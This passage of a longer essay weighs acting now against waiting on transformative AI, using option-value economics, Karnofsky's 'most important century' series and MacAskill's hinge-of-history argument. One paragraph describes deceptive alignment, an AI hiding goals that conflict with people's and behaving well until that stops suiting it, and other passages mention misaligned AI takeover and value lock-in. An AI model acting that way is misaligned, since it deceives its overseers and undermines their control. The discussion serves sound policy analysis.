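A more respectable reason for waiting is that experts have no settled opinion on when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky takes this seriously in *AI Timelines*. Writing in 2021, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, with an even chance by about 2060. No expert consensus contradicted or supported him, because no field existed to study the question. AI researchers know how to build the systems, but Karnofsky compared asking them for a date to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

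Karnofsky then set out the sceptic's position. To the sceptic, the claim that this century may be the most important in history is wild and resembles past delusions of grandeur. Ordinary readers can't trust themselves to assess the arguments, and the people making them form a small, homogeneous group that may be telling itself a story. So the sceptic asks to hear from them again when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change. Karnofsky said he had felt most of this himself, and rejected only the conclusion.

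Karnofsky's main reason is the lack of time. He asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist. It would be a very bad idea to wait decades for a field to form before trying to reduce emissions. The sceptic's approach adds the time needed to create a scientific discipline to the lead time of everything else. Events since then support him. The year 2036 is now only ten years away, and although many more people study the question, they still disagree, with medians ranging from 2027 to the 2050s.

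He also argues that taking the hypothesis seriously is the quickest way to find out if it is wrong, citing Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. When he and his colleagues first asked AI researchers and economists for objections, he and his colleagues couldn't state their arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote technical reports and commissioned outside reviews, and he came away more convinced than before. His point is a good reason to publish arguments and pay people to attack them, but it gives much less support to costly policies. Critics chosen and paid by a believer are also a weaker test than an independent field would be.

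Finally, Karnofsky thinks scepticism this general is a bad policy, because anyone who always insists on consensus will miss every important problem in its early years. He would rather risk deluding himself than be sure of failing when it matters most. But a standard lower than consensus also lets in false alarms, perhaps many for each real danger. He limits the damage by asking people to look hard for flaws first. Even so, how far to lower the standard depends on how much is lost by acting on a false alarm, and his argument doesn't include an estimate of that loss.

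*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds two historical cases. In the first, scientists predicted the ozone hole before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. A policy of waiting for evidence would have removed the reason to collect it. In the second, British American Tobacco tried to delay action on smoking by campaigning to deny that its health risks were urgent. The tobacco case is a reason to check who benefits when somebody calls for more research, though plenty of people who call for more research on AI have nothing to gain.

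### The option value of waiting

Economists have a well-developed theory of when to wait, and under it waiting is often better even when acting now would do more good than harm. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from decisions about developing natural land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A government that preserves a forest today can still let farmers clear it later, but if it lets them clear it today, it can't restore the forest after discovering that it was valuable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a parallel theory for businesses in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, where the irreversible step is spending money on a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent.

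Their common core is a simple inequality. Let *A* and *B* be the uncertain values of two choices. Someone who decides after learning the truth can take the better choice in every case, and so gets the average of the best outcomes. Someone who decides beforehand gets only the better of the two averages, which is never larger:

E[max(*A*, *B*)] ≥ max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The difference is the option value of waiting, which exists even for people who don't dislike risk. But as Fisher stresses, nobody gains by postponing a decision unless they expect to know more later. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay brings no benefit if nothing can resolve the ignorance.

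An example with two periods shows how strong the case for waiting can be. Suppose a safety measure has an unrecoverable cost of 40 units and prevents 100 units of harm if a certain danger is real, which has a 50% chance. A government that acts now spends 40 and prevents 50 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 10. But suppose it will know by the next period whether the danger is real, and the measure will work just as well then. If it waits, it will spend the 40 only if the danger is real. It gains 60 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 30, three times the gain from acting now.

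The example so far assumes that the danger cannot strike until the second period. Suppose instead that, if the danger is real, it has a 14% chance of striking during the wait, the figure the broad curve gives for delaying a one-year measure by three years. The average gain from waiting falls from 30 to about 26, still far more than the 10 from acting now. But if the measure costs only 10 units, acting now gains 40 and waiting gains about 39, so acting is slightly better. On the narrow curve, where the chance of striking during the wait is 0.3%, waiting gains about 45 and is better even at that lower cost.

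The general condition for acting now is that the expected loss from being late exceeds the expected saving from discovering that the measure is unnecessary:

*q* × *p* × (*H* − *C*) > *s* × (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that the measure prevents, and *C* is its cost. The chance that a real danger strikes during the wait is *q*, and the chance that a false alarm is discovered in that time is *s*. The condition assumes that a government that has learned nothing by the end of the wait will adopt the measure. With the example's numbers, acting now is better if *q* is larger than the figures below.

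| Cost of the measure | If a false alarm is certain to come to light | If there is a one in four chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 3% |
| 40 | 67% | 17% |

A modest chance of early arrival can therefore justify taking a cheap measure now while an expensive one waits. The chance of learning more matters as much as the cost. Ord's claim that the uncertainty won't resolve in time in effect means that *s* is small, but his reasons concern the date AI will arrive. People might learn whether a measure is necessary without learning when AI will arrive, for example if research showed that alignment was much easier or harder than they had thought.

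Waiting can have value even if the uncertainty never resolves. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, sees little sign that the uncertainty over problems such as global warming and species extinction will ever go away. In his model, new information arrives continually but the future is always uncertain, and this continuing uncertainty still raises the level of damage at which a government should adopt a costly policy. A planner who accepts Ord's view of the date should therefore ask what smaller discoveries the next few years might bring.

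### Irreversible harm and irreversible cost

Option value can favour either delay or early action, depending on which step people can't undo. Money spent on a policy is usually gone for good, which favours waiting. Environmental damage can also be permanent, which favours acting before it happens. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case where the two effects are almost equal. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

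A standard cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy at once, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage proves high is better still, by $0.087 billion. Pindyck then halves the rate at which the pollutant breaks down, from 2% a year to 1%, which makes the damage last longer. Adopting at once is now better than waiting, by $0.162 billion. This fairly small change reverses the advice, though partly because slower decay also makes the pollution more harmful overall.

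His next variation returns to the original decay rate but makes the future damage either $0 or $40 a ton, which leaves the average unchanged. The advantage of waiting grows to $0.506 billion. Under both ranges of damage, a government that waits still adopts the policy in the bad case, so it gains only the money it saves in the good case, and the good case is now better. Greater uncertainty about a problem's severity can therefore favour delay, even though greater uncertainty about when it arrives makes quick measures urgent.

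The results differ because the harm occurs differently in each case. In Pindyck's model, a government that waits ten years suffers ten years of extra pollution, but the policy then works as well as ever. With AI takeover, a government that acts too late may lose the policy's entire benefit and any chance to correct the mistake. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management literature that not every decision made in stages is a real option. It is one only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful decision still to make. Waiting for clarity about takeover could fail all three conditions.

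Climate economists haven't agreed on which irreversibility usually matters more. Pindyck reports Charles Kolstad's finding that when a policy's cost is partly unrecoverable, uncertainty may raise or lower the best initial level of emissions. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, says unrecoverable costs often have the larger effect, though he then reexamines that finding for cases with a tipping point. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is worth more when learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

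On the broad curve, transformative AI is much closer to the second situation, at least for dangers that nobody can study well in advance. But the case for acting also depends on how much of the cost can be recovered. If a government could recover three quarters of the 40 units after discovering a false alarm, a 17% chance of an early strike would be enough to justify the expensive measure, down from 67%. In climate research, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* similarly finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

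### What can people learn by waiting?

The theory of waiting can support opposite AI policies, depending on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one, sector by sector. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever happen. The best course is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely. A technology with a higher growth rate generally calls for slower adoption, because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities.

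Using AI is the irreversible step here, so the option worth preserving is to wait before using it. Option value is a reason not to rush into an expensive safety policy, but it is also a reason not to rush to deploy AI. Someone who cites it as an argument against preparation should therefore explain why it doesn't apply at least as strongly to deployment.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn simply because time passes, which he calls "lab learning". If harms come to light only when people use AI widely, slow adoption means slow learning. To illustrate his model, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Adopting it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But by the second period everyone knows whether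 it does damage, and they continue only if it doesn't, which is worth 0.6 on average, for a total gain of 0.4. If nobody can reverse the adoption, however, the second period brings another average loss of 0.2, for a total loss of 0.4.

Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms that mainly concern him, which are lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. It gives little guidance on AI takeover, where the first clear evidence from use might come too late for anyone to respond. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For most risks it favours an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which developers release a technology in stages and tighten safeguards as problems appear, because premature rules often do more harm than good. It considers this strategy insufficient for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole.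 Its example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to show by calculation that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere.

Google DeepMind deliberately puts off work on even some severe risks. For example, it leaves the particular dangers of superintelligence to later research because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how the dangerous capabilities arise. Waiting has option value here, and it is sensible if enough time is left later. The company expects to see such risks coming because AI capabilities rarely jump when computing power and research effort grow smoothly. But smooth progress can still be fast, and the company concedes that if AI speeds up AI research, new capabilities might appear before anyone has prepared for them. Its answer is to use AI to speed up safety research as well. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in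 pace makes this the weakest part of the plan, since a capability that seemed five years away may now be much closer.

Waiting could also give people false confidence. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, each period without a disaster is a reason to think the risk is lower. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses deceptive alignment, in which an AI system conceals that its goals conflict with what people want. Such a system would behave well for as long as that suited it, so years without incident would reassure people without making them safer. The report concludes that if such deception is common and progress is extremely rapid, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for the necessary work. It adds that governments must weigh the cost of preparing for a risk that may never arise.

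People can avoid part of this dilemma by paying for information. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm can deploy a new AI system, wait, or pay a limited sum for a trial. A firm that waits sees how the technology develops but learns nothing about using it in its own business. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends comparable steps for governments, including public transparency from AI companies, access for independent researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures commit a government to little and can take effect fairly quickly, so on a broad timeline they are among the most harmful to delay. They would also make a government more likely to discover a false alarm before spending heavily on it. Anyone who wants better evidence before taking expensive action therefore has good reason to set them up now.

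## Would the present still be unusually important if transformative AI were decades away?

In 2021, Karnofsky argued in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, that this may be the most important century in history. He thought at the time that transformative AI was about as likely to arrive after 2060 as before, so his argument didn't depend on the short timelines that many people now hold. Parts of it don't depend on AI at all. The series begins with the emptiness of the galaxy and the history of economic growth, and turns to forecasting AI only later.

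### Karnofsky's argument and his estimates

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky summarised his series in three claims. Humanity or its successors could eventually build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. They could do so much sooner than most people imagine if they could copy or automate the minds that do research, because 100,000 years of progress might then take ten years, or one. AI could provide that automation, probably this century.

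The civilisation matters to the argument because its character might be permanent. If people lived as detailed computer simulations, for example, the designers could make their simulated environment reset whenever society began to change in a way the designers disliked. Whoever controlled the expansion might then fix the settlements' values for billions of years, which is called value lock-in.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated about a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate science would arrive by 2100. If it did, he saw at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these figures gives about a 33% chance that humans lose their central role and a 17% chance that their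 replacements could also create such a civilisation. Karnofsky rounded the odds to between 15% and 30%, depending on how strictly one reads "most important century".

He based his dates on several methods, including a survey of AI researchers. Another method, biological anchors, estimated how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks, and when that would become affordable. The lowest figures came from a method called semi-informative priors.

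| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall view | More than 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% (range 1–18%) | 13% (range 3–25%) | 20% (range 5–35%) |

### What if only the most cautious method were right?

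A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the detailed evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to set a prior for artificial general intelligence using almost no information about AI itself. Karnofsky explains the idea by imagining someone who went into isolation when AI research began. Once a year, this person hears how long people have been trying, how much they have invested, and that they have not succeeded yet.

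The mathematics comes from an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After *n* failures in a row, Laplace's solution gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2020, which implies a 1.5% chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But Laplace's rule gives too high a chance here, since it would have given researchers an even chance of success in their first year. Davidson started from a much lower chance. He also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, which makes the coming decades count for more relative to the effort so far.

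If Davidson's central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 were the best available, Karnofsky's other probabilities would give a 10% chance that humans stop being the main force in world events as a result, and a 5% chance that this century also settles the future of the galaxy. These chances are less than a third of what Karnofsky believed, but they would still be extraordinary for any century.

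The case for urgency would be weakened more. An 8% chance spread evenly over the 15 years to 2036 is about 1.6% for any three of them. Delaying a quick measure by three years would therefore lose about 1.6% of its value, compared with 14% on the broad curve in the previous section. If the measure would prevent 8 million expected deaths when ready in time, the delay would lead to about 130,000 more expected deaths. This is a lot, but a government that expected to learn something useful in the meantime could reasonably wait. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to wait, even the cheapest measure was worth taking at once only if the chance of an early strike was at least 3%.

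Davidson deliberately left out most of what people know about AI, though, so readers need not rely on his figures alone. He also chose a demanding target, AGI, which *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Karnofsky notes that transformative AI might not need to be that general. Forecasters who consider the information Davidson left out expect transformative AI much sooner than his figures suggest.

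### Why Karnofsky calls every view of the future "wild"

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky responds to the charge that it is a delusion of grandeur to think the present is unusually important. He argues that the alternatives are just as strange.

Karnofsky first considers a "conservative" who agrees that humanity will spread through the galaxy but thinks it will take 500 years, or even 100,000 years in which civilisations repeatedly rise and fall. By Karnofsky's rough estimate, filling the galaxy would then take another 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft. Even 100,000 years is less than 0.01% of that. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the difference between the conservative's timeline and Karnofsky's is narrower than a pixel. Both timelines put people alive today among the first of an enormous number who will ever live.

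A sceptic thinks that the expansion will never happen, perhaps because settling other planets is impossible, nobody will want to do it, or humanity will die out first. Karnofsky gives these and similar possibilities more than a 50% chance in total, but he finds it strange to be confident that the expansion won't happen. Humanity built its first computers and spacecraft within the last century, and a confident sceptic has to be sure that it will never go much further, however long it lasts. Even human extinction wouldn't necessarily prove the sceptic right, since misaligned AI that destroyed humanity could itself spread through the galaxy.

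Karnofsky traces the strangeness to the fact that the galaxy looks empty even though expanding through it seems feasible. The best explanation he knows of is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that humanity has already taken the least likely steps toward expanding. He says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him far from his view, because whatever stopped other species from expanding would probably stop humans too.

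This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the hypothesis only because it's strange, but it provides almost no evidence about dates. The conservative's 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries, and Karnofsky calculates that on such a view any particular century has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that launches the galactic civilisation. He needs other evidence to single out this century.

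### Why present growth can't last

Some of that evidence comes from economics. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. At that rate the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. After 10,000 years, each would have to support about 10¹⁶. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) puts the figure at 10¹⁹ in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and credits the argument to a 2009 post by the economist Robin Hanson.

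Some readers objected that people can create ever more value without using more material. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with absurdly generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of somebody's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and imagine a galaxy in which every atom is a person living a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would exceed even that galaxy's total value in a little over 9,100 years. Karnofsky grants that he hasn't proved such growth impossible, but the trend is only a couple of hundred years old, and he sees no good reason to expect it to last another 10,000 years.

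Unless the economy shrinks for long periods, at most about 82 more centuries can match the present growth rate, so this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Karnofsky expects this period of rapid growth to end in stagnation, collapse or explosive growth.

He leans towards an explosion, since growth accelerated over most of history. When his colleague David Roodman extrapolated that acceleration, the curve implied explosive growth at some point between 2043 and 2065. This is weak evidence for a date because growth has been fairly steady for about 200 years, and Roodman warned that his model can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. MacAskill adds that growth in the richest countries already seems to be slowing, and that population trends suggest it will slow further.

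A period can be unusual without being important. If growth fades, people in the distant future may find the 20th and 21st centuries remarkable even though decisions made then had little effect on their lives. MacAskill suggests that fast growth might matter because, if the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to encounter one while they are inventing things quickly.

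He considers this the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. He defines how influential a time is as how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do if people spend it directly then rather than invest it. By his reasoning, even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But he also thinks that rapid change takes away one advantage of people who care about the distant future. Few others fund projects whose benefits take a very long time to arrive, so the best ones are still available, but such projects need a stable world.

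### Living on a single planet

If humanity spreads to other stars, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation with many planets. MacAskill gives several reasons why the time before that might be unusually influential. A single disaster could destroy all of civilisation. The economy is tiny compared with what it could become, so any sum is an unusually large share of the total. People can also reach nearly everyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years and one across the galaxy would take 100,000.

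MacAskill thinks this should change people's minds considerably, but he has two reservations. The first is that spreading out may not make humanity much safer. A second planet protects best against disasters such as asteroid strikes, and the chance of a major strike is only about 1 in 100 million a year. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and attributed almost two thirds of it to misaligned superintelligence. A hostile superintelligence could probably reach a second planet almost as easily as the first.

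MacAskill's other reservation is that people may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then mainly within the solar system for much longer. Light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour, so even then one group could influence everyone else fairly easily. Someone who fully accepts the single-planet argument would have no reason to think this century is more influential than the next.

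### From an important era to an urgent decade

Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for our generation". Some readers of his growth argument responded similarly, asking him to call back in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies that far more people will live over the coming billions of years than in the next few generations, and that actions today, such as reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, might matter to all of them. This is a good reason to care about the distant future, but it doesn't explain why people in 2050 couldn't do the same work equally well.

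The rule from the previous section shows how large the gap is. A three-year delay loses a share of the work's value equal to the chance that the decisive event falls in the three years just after the work would be ready. The table below gives this share for several views of the event's date. All the figures except those for the broad curve assume that the probability is spread evenly within each period.

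| View of the date | Chance that it falls in a given three years |
|---|---|
| Any time in the next 100,000 years (the slower conservative view) | 0.003% |
| Any time in the next 8,200 years (the growth argument) | 0.04% |
| Semi-informative priors, 2021–2036 | 1.6% |
| Semi-informative priors, 2036–2060 | 0.6% |
| Karnofsky in 2021, for 2021–2036 | At least 2% |
| Karnofsky in 2021, for 2036–2060 | About 5% |
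| The broad curve with a median of 2038, from one to four years ahead | 14% |

On the growth argument alone, the loss from a delay is less than a three-hundredth of what it is on the broad curve. That could still be a large loss if the whole future of the galaxy were at stake, but the result would then depend on multiplying an enormous stake by a tiny probability, which the argument from uncertain dates avoids.

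A real chance of early arrival closes most of the gap. Karnofsky's 2021 estimates have a median of 2060, which now looks late, but under them even quick projects are at least 50 times as urgent as they are under the growth argument. Slow projects are more urgent still, because the probability of arrival per year is higher after 2036. Someone who held those views in 2021 had most to lose by delaying projects that would take 15 years or more, such as building a research field.

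Early choices that persist can also make action urgent, even if transformative AI is decades away. If the first international rules for AI were likely to last for generations, the time to influence them would be while governments were writing them. But the effects of early action have to be predictable as well as lasting. Karnofsky, in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, accepts that earlier centuries also shaped the coming transition, but he thinks their effects were so chaotic that nobody could have deliberately directed them. People trying to influence an event in 2090 today face some of the same difficulty.

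If preparing for transformative AI takes a long time, the present can be unusually important even when its arrival date is distant and certain. In a 2014 article, Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They doubted that people would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but thought people were treating AI in more or less that way.

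If the aliens will arrive in exactly 30 years and preparation is certain to take ten, then by the simple rule people lose nothing by relaxing for the first 20. But nobody has ever prepared for aliens, so the time needed is uncertain. Suppose it could be anywhere from 5 to 45 years, with every length equally likely. People would then have a 37.5% chance of finishing too late if they started today, and a 45% chance if they started in three years. In expectation, the delay loses 7.5% of the value of being ready, even though everyone knows the arrival date.

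The harm from delay depends only on the gap between when AI arrives and when the work is finished, so not knowing how long the work will take can make it urgent in the same way as not knowing when AI will arrive. Russell's asteroid example also relies on uncertainty about how long the work will take. For AI, both the arrival date and the length of the work are uncertain.

The comparison with aliens is less helpful in other ways. The aliens already exist and are on their way, whereas people are building AI and could change its design or slow its arrival. A message that revealed nothing about the aliens would also leave people unsure what to prepare for, so much of the early work might be wasted. Karnofsky himself ends the series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. He advises people to take whatever robustly good steps they can now and otherwise get into a better position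 to act later.

### Is "most important century" too vague?

Critics of the series complain that Karnofsky never says how to measure the importance of a century, so nobody can compare this one with any other. He opens by claiming only that this "could" be the most important century, and gives probabilities later. He also treats his own view and the conservative one as the same "in the scheme of things", though the series is supposed to be about this century in particular. He lists many ways the present is unusual without always showing how they make transformative AI more likely. *Why this isn't the most important century*, an essay on the Progress Forum, adds that being unable to imagine a wilder century doesn't mean that one won't come.

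Karnofsky's supplementary post partly answers this by distinguishing two meanings of "most important century". The weaker is that this century is the best chance that humans as they are now will ever have to shape what comes after them. The stronger is that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because it locks in the values of a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. If AI that can automate science arrives this century, he gives the weaker claim at least a 50% chance and the stronger one at least 25%. These claims are specific enough to dispute, but they still don't include a measure for ranking centuries.

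Karnofsky also says that he chose the phrase "most important century" mainly as a wake-up call, and that he would still consider the general idea importantly right if something even more remarkable happened in five billion years. This suggests that he should have made a more modest claim, but very few decisions depend on how this century ranks. In a comment on an animated version of the argument, also called *The Most Important Century*, one reader asked what would follow if this were only the 17th most important century. Probably nothing would change for someone deciding whether to start a safety project this year. That person needs to know how likely transformative AI is in the years just after the project would finish, and Karnofsky gave definite figures for this.

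## Is it too improbable that we live at the most influential time in history?

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim long before Karnofsky's series, writing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He believed that if people acted wisely in these centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy.

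MacAskill found only one argument that Parfit gave for this claim. In a 2015 talk, Parfit said that an asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet. MacAskill examined the claim and concluded in 2020 that it was quite unlikely to be true. The question matters to him because, if a later time will be more influential, people who care about the distant future may do more good by saving their money for it than by spending it now.

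### The time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill knows of two pictures of history that could justify Parfit's claim. One is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and soon has the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and come through safely, while others perish. Humanity's dangerous period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered viruses may make it worse. It will end when people become wise enough to control such technologies, or when they have settled too many planets for a single disaster to reach them all.

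This picture supports Parfit only if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk of extinction were 10% in every century. Humanity could then expect to last only about ten centuries, so preventing extinction in this one would gain roughly that much time. If the risk instead fell to almost nothing afterwards, surviving this century could secure billions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People must also be able to do something about the danger, because otherwise it gives them no reason to act.

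The other picture is value lock-in, in which a coming technology lets whoever controls it fix their values permanently. MacAskill associates it mainly with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In their account, recursive self-improvement could make an AI system more intelligent than all of humanity combined within days or weeks. What happens to every reachable star would then depend on human preferences if people had aligned the system, and on the system's own goals if they hadn't. Lock-in could also happen without extinction, through a permanent dictatorship. A takeover by misaligned AI fits both pictures.

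### One chance in a million trillion

MacAskill turned Parfit's remark into a hypothesis precise enough to test, that people alive today are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "very most influential" as the top million. Influence, as in the previous section, means the good that a unit of resources can be expected to do if people spend it directly. The hypothesis is bolder than Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries, and it assumes that humanity has an enormous future.

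His main objection starts from a rule Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, before looking at any particular evidence, people should reason as if they had been drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. If *n* people ever live, the prior probability of being among the *m* most influential is then *m*/*n*. The same rule gives a random Scot a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland, which seems right.

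MacAskill then estimates *n*. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10⁷ centuries. With a billion people in each century, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, each with as many people as the Earth, the total would be

10¹⁶ × 10⁸ = 10²⁴

or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is therefore 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. A poker player has about that chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people ever live, the probability is one in 100 million.

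Good evidence can overcome a low prior, but here it would have to be extremely strong. The usual measure of strength is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. To get from one in 100 million to one in ten, the factor has to be

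(1/9) ÷ (1/10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷

or about 10 million. For comparison, MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that 100 counts as "decisive". The case for a time of perils or for lock-in consisted, when he wrote, of informal arguments about the future that few outside critics had examined. He saw no reason to give them 3 million times the weight of a good trial.

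### Why the claim looks "fishy"

Improbable things happen all the time, so a low prior isn't enough to make a claim suspicious. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up, the chance of getting that particular sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet anyone watching should believe what they see. MacAskill then supposes that the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit in turn. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the order could also mean that nobody shuffled. An observer who had been 99.9% sure of the shuffle should become almost certain that it never happened, because a 0.1% chance is vastly greater than 1 in 10⁶⁸.

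MacAskill calls such claims "fishy" and counts the hinge hypothesis among them. The rival explanation is that people who think they live at the hinge of history are mistaken. Events of their own time are more vivid to them than those of the past or future. In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". People who want more done about extinction also have a motive to believe that the risk is high, and MacAskill admits that he has this motive himself.

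An earlier version of his argument, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), assumes that in one century out of a hundred, people have strong-seeming evidence that theirs is the decisive time when it isn't. MacAskill considers this conservative, given the rise of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. Evidence of this kind then has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises the post's prior of 1 in 100,000 for the present century to only about 1 in 1,000.

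People have also wrongly judged their own time to be ordinary. One commenter pointed out that the Roman poet Lucretius and, much later, Isaac Newton both noticed how many inventions were recent, but decided that their age was nothing special because the world, or humanity, was young and still catching up. MacAskill replied that failing to notice some revolutions doesn't make people more reliable when they announce one. That is fair, but the examples do show that assuming our time is probably ordinary has a poor record too.

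### What if the future is short?

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is not the one Parfit had in mind. Parfit thought the present was special because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's hypothesis includes the assumption that humanity *will* survive and spread to the stars. If people learned that MacAskill's hypothesis was true, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, which is the reverse of what Parfit meant.

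Mogensen suggests replacing the assumption with a weaker one, that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Someone who thinks extinction is quite possible can accept this, but it changes the prior completely. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, alive now or in the future. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being among the million most influential is E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures. This can be very different from 1/E(*N*), one divided by the expected number.

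Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last, and a 90% chance of a trillion trillion people. Then 1/E(*N*) is still about one in a million trillion, because the long future dominates the average of *N*. The short future dominates the average of 1/*N*:

E(1/*N*) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure. Mogensen adds that counting past people wouldn't make the argument work. About 100 billion people have already lived, and including them would limit the prior to 1 in 100,000. But nobody can send money to the past, and MacAskill himself thinks people today are more influential than any earlier generation.

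William Kiely had made a similar objection in a comment under the 2019 post. In one of his examples, humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in each of the next thousand centuries, and the prior probability that this century is the most influential of those to come is almost 5%. MacAskill conceded that he had "messed up this bit" and later corrected the post. But he replied that influence over a small future is worth little, so people deciding what to do should consider only the large futures, where the chance of being among the most influential is still tiny. Kiely answered that a future may be small because people who had the power to make it large failed to do so.

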